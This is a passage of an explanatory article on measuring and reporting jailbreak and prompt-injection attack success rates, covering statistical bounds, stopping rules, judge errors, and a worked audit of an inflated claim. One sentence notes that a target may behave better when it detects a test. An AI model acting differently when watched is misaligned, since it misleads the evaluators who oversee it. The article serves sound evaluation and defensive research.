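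With u = 5% and λ = 1, each failure multiplies her money by 1.05, so it reaches 20 after 62 failures in a row. That is only three more than a fixed test needs, but a single success divides her money by 20. With λ = 0.5 she needs 122 failures in a row, but a success cancels the gains from only about 26 failures.

Howard and colleagues report that their intervals can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones, but the loss of statistical power can still be large. In the reading-app simulation, when the app had a small real effect, a method of this kind detected it by 200 pupils per group in 17% to 21% of trials, while a test planned for that size detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the method detected it in about 90% of trials.

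Several groups have applied confidence sequences to AI systems. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) constructs them for the noisy-vote defence of image classifiers, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for general model evaluation. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's responses to a prompt until the interval for the rate of bad responses lies entirely above or below the permitted rate.

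The choice of sequence matters a lot when successes are rare. The formula in the hallucination paper has the same margin whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%. With this formula, a run with no successes would need about 1,220 responses to show a rate below 5%, while the bet with λ = 1 needs 62. Howard and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with a true rate of 1%. A margin of this type was far too wide, while one designed for counts of successes worked well.

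A confidence sequence can be used even if the chance of success changes between attempts. The intervals of Howard and colleagues then cover the average chance over the attempts made so far, which may differ from the chance on the next attempt. A tester who starts with the easy goals and stops early has therefore measured only those. She should put the goals in random order and, if she makes several attempts on each, treat each goal's success rate as one observation.

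### No successes in n attempts

With a constant p and independent attempts, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n attempts fail, equals 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Testers often make 520 attempts, one for each harmful request in the widely used AdvBench set. If all of them fail, p could still be as high as about 0.58%. In the worst case, where every goal has that p, about 44% of goals would break within 100 attempts. If the 0.58% instead came from a few goals that always break, ASR@100 would also be 0.58%. A run with no successes and only one attempt per goal can't distinguish these cases, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who retries.

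After 520 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is the same whether the tester planned to make exactly 520 attempts or to stop early at the first success, because 520 straight failures are equally likely under both plans. A tester who had no plan needs a confidence sequence, which remains valid whenever she stops. If she gives equal weight to all possible success rates when constructing it, her upper limit after 520 failures is about 1.8%, three times the fixed-plan limit.

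The upper limit also needs adjusting if the judge misses successes. With a true-positive rate of 90%, it rises from 0.58% to 0.64%. Similar prompts can have a bigger effect. Many test sets contain families of requests written from one template, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation for the final figure.

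A developer can also get a clean run, one with no successful attacks, by starting again. Suppose she plans 59 attempts, but patches the system and restarts the count whenever one succeeds. If the patches don't help and the true success rate stays at 5%, each run has a 4.8% chance of being clean, and she has a 22% chance of getting a clean run within five tries. Publishing only that run would hide up to four earlier runs in which an attack succeeded. Even if the patches work, she still needs to report the earlier runs so that readers can see how many chances she had.

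### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean result should reduce someone's belief that a system is unsafe. The answer depends on two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of the test finds harm if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. When n independent trials find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

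[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

The table uses Kaur's examples, most of which are illustrations rather than measurements. A "search" is a complete adaptive search, which Kaur calls a campaign. The last column applies to someone who was 50% sure beforehand that the system was unsafe.

| Test that finds nothing | q₁ (unsafe) | q₀ (acceptable) | Odds multiplied by | Belief falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
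| 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 search | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 search | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 5 searches | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 12% |
| Any number of searches | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

A failed search is weak evidence that a system is acceptable if the search breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. Such a search rarely fails against either kind, so a failure is mostly due to chance. If the search breaks only 10% of acceptable systems, one failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. According to a caption in Kaur's paper, the two kinds of search differ by two orders of magnitude, but the listed figures imply a factor of about five per search, measured in bits of information.

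Ordinary prompt sets need more prompts as harm becomes rarer. If the acceptable rate of harm is half the unsafe rate, cutting the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold takes 458 prompts with no harmful response when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common harms but not for rare catastrophic ones, and recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for the rare ones.

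#### Are the trials independent?

According to the formula, each clean search with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10% divides the odds by nine, so five clean searches reduce them 59,049-fold. This holds only if each search has its own 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system. But the 90% may come from a method that always breaks nine unsafe systems out of ten and never breaks the tenth, perhaps because it has an unusual filter. If the method's result on each acceptable system is also fixed, all five searches on a given target will have the same result, and together they reduce the odds only ninefold.

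Kaur asks for each repeat of an adaptive search to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed, but a new seed doesn't help if every run would miss the same attacks. Searches that use different methods are more likely to fail for different reasons, although the tester then has to estimate q₁ and q₀ for each.

#### Are there only two possible rates?

The formula compares two exact rates, and the choice of rates can affect the result as much as the data. With an unsafe rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds 14-fold. If the acceptable rate is 0.1%, the same 520 prompts reduce them about 110-fold.

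Comparing only two fixed rates can also lead to odd conclusions. In the 1% and 0.5% case, one harmful response in 520 reduces the odds of the unsafe rate about sevenfold, since an unsafe system would produce five on average. This is correct if no other rates are possible, but someone who had thought the true rate was probably zero should become more worried after seeing that response. The 3/n bound avoids the problem because it doesn't require a choice of two rates, but it doesn't give the probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe.

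The tester must also estimate q₁ and q₀. She can estimate q₁ by running the search on a model known to have the weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Estimating q₀ is harder because she needs systems she already knows to be acceptable. If the target behaves better when it detects a test, a q₁ measured on the control will be too high, and the clean result will look like stronger evidence than it is.

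### Why an empty adaptive search is harder to interpret

Software engineers have faced this problem for years in *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. A fuzzer can run for a week without finding a fault, and its operator must still decide whether to stop.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once. The "species" of an input is whatever it makes the program do, such as the path it takes through the code or the fault it triggers. If f₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new kind is about

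f₁/n

This is the Good–Turing estimator, first published in 1953. A companion paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), also gives an estimate of the number of undiscovered kinds, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Suppose 10,000 inputs trigger no fault, 20 kinds of behaviour appear once and 10 appear twice. The chance that the next input shows something new is about 0.2%, and about 20 kinds remain undiscovered.

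A fault would itself be a new kind of behaviour, so Böhme uses the 0.2% as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a fault. With independent inputs, the 3/n rule gives a tighter bound of 0.03%. The species method is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour remains unexplored. A red-team tester could likewise sort a model's responses into kinds, such as different forms of refusal and partial help, but the estimates would depend on how finely she sorted them.

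#### The bias from adaptive sampling

Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws from one unchanging source. An adaptive fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, so its chance of finding a fault is supposed to rise as it runs. The same is true of a red-team search that learns from refusals. Suppose the search's chance of success starts near zero and rises by 0.001 percentage points with each attempt. Its first 520 attempts would all fail about 26% of the time. The 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 0.58% on the chance of success, but that chance would reach 2% by attempt 2,000.

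An adaptive search can also get stuck. If its last 400 attempts are small variations on one bad idea, all 520 attempts may contain little more information than the first 120.

Böhme tested the species estimates with AFL, a popular adaptive fuzzer, which ran on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias despite the adaptive sampling, and they became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more inputs. These results are encouraging, but the study was preliminary and covered ordinary software, where a fuzzer can run vast numbers of inputs, while a red-team search may make only a few hundred attempts on a goal.

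In the companion paper, Böhme calls for methods to correct the bias and suggests one from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It weights each observation by one divided by its chance of entering the sample, so observations the search was more likely to find count for less.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a related correction for AI agents. It bounds the chance that the next session in ordinary use will show a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The method uses the kind of bet described earlier, so a developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. With the correction, if a type of task makes up 1% of ordinary use and 10% of the test, a new failure on it counts as one tenth of a failure.

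In one experiment on records of coding agents, which sorted failures into 538 kinds, the method needed about 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The experiment used uniform sampling, so it didn't test the correction for adaptive choice.

The correction requires the tester to know how likely she was to choose each task and how common that task is in ordinary use. She can know both when she draws tasks from a list, but usually knows neither when a model writes new attack prompts, some of which ordinary users might never write. Even where the correction works, the result describes failures in ordinary use, not the risk from a determined attacker. *CART* (2026), a red-teaming method that uses each test to help choose the next, found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, but it presents them as discoveries, not as estimates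 of how often deployed systems fail.

The tester can avoid much of the difficulty by counting complete searches instead of attempts. If she runs one search on each of 100 randomly chosen goals, resets the attacker each time and breaks none of them, she can be 95% confident that the search would break at most about 3% of such goals within its budget. With only ten goals, the upper limit is 26%. Neither limit applies to a larger budget.

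### Stopping after weak attacks fail

All these bounds apply only to the attacks that the tester ran. A developer who stops after three old attacks fail can report a success rate of 0%, the same rate she could report if a month of skilled attacks had failed. Suppose each old attack breaks 10% of unsafe systems and 5% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's formula, three independent failures would lower her belief that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 46%.

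*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak audit can pass a flawed system without any statistical error. The auditor looks for a group of at least 5% of inputs on which the system performs below a set standard. She chooses a group she suspects, draws a random case from it, and bets on the result. She can change groups at any time. One running total measures the evidence that a weak group exists, and another measures the evidence that her strategy isn't finding one.

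Zhou and colleagues simulated a question-answering system with a planted weakness in chemistry. Audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed the system because they rarely concentrated on the weak area. Adaptive audits found the weakness more often, and an auditor who already knew where it was could find it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weakness, the better auditors needed more cases to pass it. Zhou and colleagues see the extra cases as a sign of a good audit, since a strong auditor keeps finding plausible places to look.

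They also prove that an auditor using a valid procedure of this kind can't usefully declare a pass before she has used up a budget set in advance. Until then, her next try might still find the weakness. A tester can therefore stop early when she has enough evidence of a failure, but she should complete the planned search before reporting that it found nothing.

The method suits audits better than attacks because the auditor must draw cases at random from the group she has chosen. An attacker would write the worst prompt she could think of, and that prompt might succeed even if the system met the standard on average in every group. Its success would therefore not be valid evidence that the system's average falls short of the standard.

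In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues retested published defences with stronger attacks designed to adapt to them. They broke most of the defences, many of which originally had very low reported attack success rates.

A developer can check for weak attacks by running the same attacks, with the same budget, on a version of the system without the defence. If they fail there too, their failure against the defended version is no evidence that the defence works. If they succeed only without the defence, the defence does stop those attacks, but the developer still needs to test attacks designed with it in mind. She should decide how much effort to put into those attacks before she sees whether the first few fail.

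## Write the report and audit a published rate

An attack success rate alone doesn't show whether the tester stopped early, kept the best of many attacks or relied on a lenient judge. Readers can find these problems only if the tester recorded what happened. In their review of jailbreak papers, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the released code often omitted the calculation. They also warn that many of these problems can't be corrected afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

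### The minimum record

With the following items, a reader can recalculate a rate and check it for each of the errors described so far.

| Item | What to record | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether the rate counts goals, attempts or whole searches | Reading the share of goals broken as the share of attempts that worked |
| Goals | The list, where it came from, how the tester chose it, and any goals dropped | Harmless or near-duplicate goals, or goals removed because they resisted attack |
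| Budget | Attempts per goal, number of separate searches, and computation | Comparing many attempts with one |
| Stopping rule | What ended each search and what ended the whole test | Biased per-attempt rates, or a test that ended when the result looked good |
| Candidates | Every attack version and setting tried, with its score | The winner's curse |
| Target settings | Model version, system instructions, filters and temperature | Crediting the attack with an effect of the settings |
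| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold, and error rates for each target and attack | False positives that build up over many responses |
| Retest | The chosen attack's result on new goals or new responses | Success that came from luck in the selection |
| Baseline | The unmodified request with the same budget | Crediting the attack's wording with the effect of repetition |
| Log | One row for every attempt, including failures | Mistakes in any of the calculations above |

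Each row of the log should identify the goal, the attack version, the search and the attempt number. It should also record the prompt, the response, the judge's scores, any human verdict, the computation used and the reason the search continued or stopped.

Nguyen and colleagues' "minimum record for reproduction" includes failed calls to the model and judge outputs that nobody could interpret, both of which testers can easily forget. Suppose a service returns an error on 20 of 100 attempts and 16 of the other 80 succeed. The success rate is 16% if errors count as attempts and 20% if they don't. Either may be reasonable, but a reader can't tell which one the tester used if the errors are missing from the log.

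The log also needs the judge's original scores, so that readers can recalculate its verdicts. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues used, rate how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, and their study counted an average above 0.5 as a success. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that the thesis behind their paper left the rescaling step out of its equation. That step can change the verdict on a borderline answer. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5 after rescaling and fails, but it would score 0.6 and pass if a tester divided each rating by five instead.

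Averages also need an explanation of what they include. The eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 68.3% over three models when scored by keyword matching. Including the unmodified requests as a ninth row lowers the average to 62.1%. CAISI's average of 57% illustrates another reason to publish the separate results. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and a low success rate on the most damaging task may matter more than a high one on the email.

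### What the two papers recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures, preferably with a threat model that specifies the goals, the attacker's conditions and what counts as success.
2. Choose estimands that can be compared and that support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each test request really would count as a failure.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack, and correct the rates statistically if its errors differ much.

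Nguyen and colleagues extend this work with more practical detail. They ask testers to report response limits, the number of separate searches, stopping rules and what the attacker could access. They also ask testers to test unmodified requests with the same number of responses as the attack, and to repeat complete runs to show how much the results vary. They recommend plotting success against budget, and advise against combining compliance, severity and cost into a single score.

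The papers agree on the most important requirements, which are an explicit definition of success, an unmodified baseline with an equal number of attempts, and a judge checked on each kind of response it will score. Nguyen and colleagues add that matching totals do not prove a judge accurate, because a judge and a human reviewer could both mark 20 of 100 responses as successes without choosing any of the same ones. They also suggest giving the judge the same responses twice, and again with harmless changes such as different formatting, to see whether its verdicts stay the same.

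The four recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues don't include a log of attempts or a stopping rule, although their paper explains why detailed logs matter. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's errors but don't recommend correcting the success rate for them. Neither paper recommends reporting how many versions of an attack the researchers discarded, or retesting the chosen version on held-out goals. A researcher could therefore follow both sets of advice and still try 50 versions of an attack, then publish only the one that scored highest by luck.

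Maple and colleagues partly fill this gap by calling on researchers to report every configuration they tested. They argue that this takes little extra work, because anyone who reports the best configuration must already have the results for the others. Their list covers the configurations in the published experiment, so it could still omit a version that a researcher tried informally and abandoned beforehand.

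Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that in their own experiments they did not document saved attempt histories, repeated complete runs or a formal procedure for human labelling. Without the attempt histories, readers can't draw the recommended success-against-budget curve for the paper's main comparison of eight attacks.

### Shared benchmarks and official guidance

Earlier efforts to make success rates comparable focused on standardizing test conditions. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both released in 2024, gave researchers shared sets of requests and shared judges. HarmBench also recommended fixing the length of the model's responses, because it had found lower success rates with longer ones. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the lower rates were partly due to errors by the judge. Adding words to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't make it harmless, unless perhaps they retract it,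 but a longer answer may be harder to judge correctly.

JailbreakBench also specified whether the attacker can see inside the model, can only send it messages, or builds the attack on a different model. Even under standard conditions, a comparison is unfair if the judge makes more mistakes on one target than another. Maple and colleagues point out that HarmBench also doesn't address selection among versions of one attack, though they still used 100 of its 400 requests. Later work has paid more attention to these problems. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark discussed earlier, publishes its judge's false-alarm and miss rates, which readers need to interpret its results.

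Official guidance mostly covers tests of what models can do, rather than how often attacks on them succeed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, says the institute aims to encourage voluntary adoption of consistent practices. The draft covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers.

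According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, since a system that always fails on the same tasks needs different treatment from one that fails unpredictably. They use five runs per task, which would be too few to find rare failures in adversarial testing, because an attack that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all five times.

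A companion report, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A red-team tester makes the same distinction when deciding whether her interval should allow for a different choice of goals.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives more detailed advice on selection in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also advises them to divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. The Network took this division from the UK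 AI Security Institute's protocol, and calls failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

Attack testers could use most of this advice, but the Network excludes red-team testing from the document's scope. The document's percentages also need adjusting for small tests. With 100 goals, the final set would have only 20 to 30 goals, and a 50% success rate measured on 25 has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The Network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than its percentage.

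The Network also tells evaluators to state how they combine repeated trials, such as by averaging them or counting any success in k attempts as a success. It asks them to keep complete logs of the model and the judge, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Those labels would help an auditor see whether the published run was one of several "final" ones. The document gives no rule for when a search or a whole test should end. Its glossary describes preregistration (agreeing on the aims and methods before collecting data) as best practice, and a tester could set the stopping rule in a preregistered plan.

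Besides repeating attacks 25 times in its agent-hijacking tests, CAISI worked with the UK institute to develop new attacks on one random set of user tasks and then tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. CAISI doesn't say how many new attacks the team tried. If the team used the held-out tasks to pick the strongest one, the 81% may be somewhat too high, but luck is very unlikely to explain a 70-point gap.

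These tests are published experiments and don't set rules for other testers. The US government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a later draft about uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

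Unlike this American and international guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. According to the Network's summary, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test measures what it should), external validity (the results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Another team can hardly reproduce a success rate without knowing the number of attempts, but these general requirements do not oblige a developer to publish it.

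### Rates from developers and competitions

Developers usually publish safety results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model. For each attack success rate, a reader should check the number of attempts, whether the figure is for the best attack or the average one, and whether the attacker adapted to the model. Without these details, a 5% rate could mean that one old prompt worked on one request in twenty, or that a skilled attacker with 100 attempts at each goal achieved only one goal in twenty.

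The prompt-injection figures quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do state k, and some comparisons are possible even though the values of k differ. More attempts can't lower the share of goals broken, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with 10 attempts should be no higher than its 20.0% with 15, apart from sampling error. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had the lower rate at both one and 10 attempts. This is evidence that it is more robust only if both models faced the same goals, equally strong attacks and an equally accurate judge.

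A short label can keep readers from mistaking a rate per attempt for the share of goals that participants achieved. In an article for Gray Swan, which organised the public competition described earlier, Dziemian (2026) gives such a label, noting that the success rates for the 13 models count all attempts.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a research team announces that "our attack breaks 90% of requests". The auditor first asks what the 90% measures and how many attempts each request got. The team replies that it made up to five attempts on each of 100 goals and stopped trying a goal once an automated judge flagged a response as a success. This happened for 90 goals.

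She can already narrow down the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts are independent and each goal's success probability stays constant, a 90% success rate within five attempts implies a single-attempt rate between 37% (if all goals are equally hard) and 90% (if attempts on a given goal either always succeed or always fail). With a cap of 100 attempts, the lower limit would have been about 2%. Both calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

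She next asks about selection, the judge and the baseline. The team says it tested 12 versions of the attack on the same 100 goals and published the one with the highest score. It never checked the judge against human labels. For a baseline, it sent each unmodified request once, and 8% succeeded.

#### What the log shows

The team saved every attempt, so the auditor has people read the responses to the published version. They confirm 61 of the 90 successes that the judge flagged and find none among the 153 responses it rejected.

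| Attempt | Goals under attack | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 26 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | | 90 | 61 |

The first row gives a single-attempt success rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 40%. Dividing the 61 confirmed successes by all 243 attempts would give 25%, which underestimates the average across goals because harder goals received more attempts.

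The share of goals broken within five attempts is less certain. At least 61% broke, but the judge's false alarms ended 29 searches. Four of those alarms came on the fifth and last attempt. The other 25 searches might have succeeded if they had continued, so on these goals the rate with a perfect judge would have been between 61% and 86%, which is still below the advertised 90%.

The auditor can get a single estimate by treating each false alarm as the point where the tester lost sight of that goal, using the Kaplan–Meier formula for unequal caps:

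1 − (70/100)(46/60)(31/40)(21/26)(14/17) = 72%

The estimate assumes that goals with false alarms were no easier or harder to break than the others still under attack. That may be wrong, since a judge's mistakes tend to cluster on certain goals, so she also reports the range of 61% to 86%.

She then looks at how the team chose the attack. The judge's scores for the 12 versions averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, of which chance alone would produce about 4. Shrinking the winner's 90% toward the average to account for chance gives about 84%, so luck probably added around 6 points. She can't simply subtract those 6 points from the 72%, because people have reviewed only the winning version and the judge's errors may differ between versions.

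#### What needs a new test

The auditor can't tell from the log how well the attack works on new goals, so they ask for a retest on 100 goals the team has never used, drawn from the same source. A person checks each flagged response immediately, and the search continues if the flag was false. The attack achieves 68 of the 100 goals within five attempts each, while sending the unmodified request up to five times achieves 31.

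The attack therefore raises the success rate about 37 percentage points above that of plain repetition, with a standard error of at most 9 points. In the original comparison, 90% against 8%, the gain appeared to be 82 points. The attack works, but more than half of its apparent advantage came from the unequal budgets, the judge's errors and the choice of the best version.

A corrected claim could read: "On 100 new goals, our attack succeeded on 68% within five attempts (95% interval 58% to 76%), compared with 31% for the unmodified request. People confirmed every success. We chose the attack from 12 versions tested on other goals." The full report would also give the model version, its settings and the source of the goals.

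#### If the team had saved only successes

Suppose the team had kept only the 90 flagged prompts and responses. People could still read them and confirm 61, but they couldn't calculate the success rate of a single attempt. The saved files would look the same whether the judge had flagged all 90 on the first attempt or all 90 on the fifth, but the first-attempt rate by the judge's count would be 90% in the first case and 0% in the second.

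If the team had also saved each flag's attempt number, the cap and the full list of goals, the auditor could reconstruct most of the table. A goal flagged on attempt four, for example, must have had three rejected responses first. But she couldn't check whether the judge had missed successes among the rejected responses, because their text would be gone.

Without a list of goals fixed before the test, the auditor can't be sure of even the denominator. A team could start with 150 goals, drop 50 as "unsuitable" after the attack failed on them, and save the same 90 successes, although the judge had flagged only 60% of the original goals. If the results of the other 11 versions are missing too, the auditor can't estimate how much choosing the winner raised the score. She can ask for a retest only if the team still has the attack and the target model is still available.

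### Cost and the risk of spreading attacks

Storage rarely makes such a record impractical. If the prompt and response for each attempt take up 10 kilobytes together, 100,000 attempts fit into about one gigabyte. Human review is a greater burden. Reading all 243 responses in the audit would take one person about eight hours at two minutes each, and the retest needed more reading and up to 1,000 new attempts.

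The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritise, but does not say which items they should choose. A sensible order starts with what the tester already knows: the cap, the stopping rule, the list of goals, the attempt number of each success and the number of versions tried. These take little effort to write down but may be impossible to recover later. Human review of the successes that decide the result comes next, followed by a retest of the chosen attack. A team that can't run a retest can still say that it chose its attack using the same goals it reports results on.

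The more serious objection is that a published log may give attackers working prompts. CAISI's new attacks succeeded in environments they were not designed for, so a prompt from one test may well be useful elsewhere. The Network asks evaluators to retain full logs, which they can do without publishing them, but the Princeton researchers call the release of transcripts a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of AI agents. Their case is much stronger for customer-service tests, where a transcript shows a wrong refund, than for tests where it contains prompts that bypass a model's safeguards.

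A tester can instead publish outcomes without prompts or responses. Each row would have codes for the goal and the attack version, the attempt number, the judge's scores and any human verdict. From these rows, readers could recalculate every figure the auditor took from the log in the example, including the single-attempt rate, the range of 61% to 86% and the adjustment for 12 versions. They would have to trust the human verdicts and couldn't check whether the goals were harmful.

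An independent reviewer could check both by reading the full log in confidence. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the reviewer can confirm she has the original. The tester could still have removed failed runs before creating the fingerprint, so it doesn't prove that the log is complete.

Keeping the goals private also keeps them useful for longer. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which developed a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, told FedScoop that models learn and overfit to widely distributed tests. But outsiders can't check a private set for harmless requests like those that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a public one. Publishing a random sample of the goals would let readers judge their quality without exposing the whole set.

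Outcomes alone can still help an attacker if the codes reveal which kinds of request a system handles badly. The tester could publish totals for broad categories instead, but then readers could not resample individual goals for a confidence interval or compare two attacks goal by goal.
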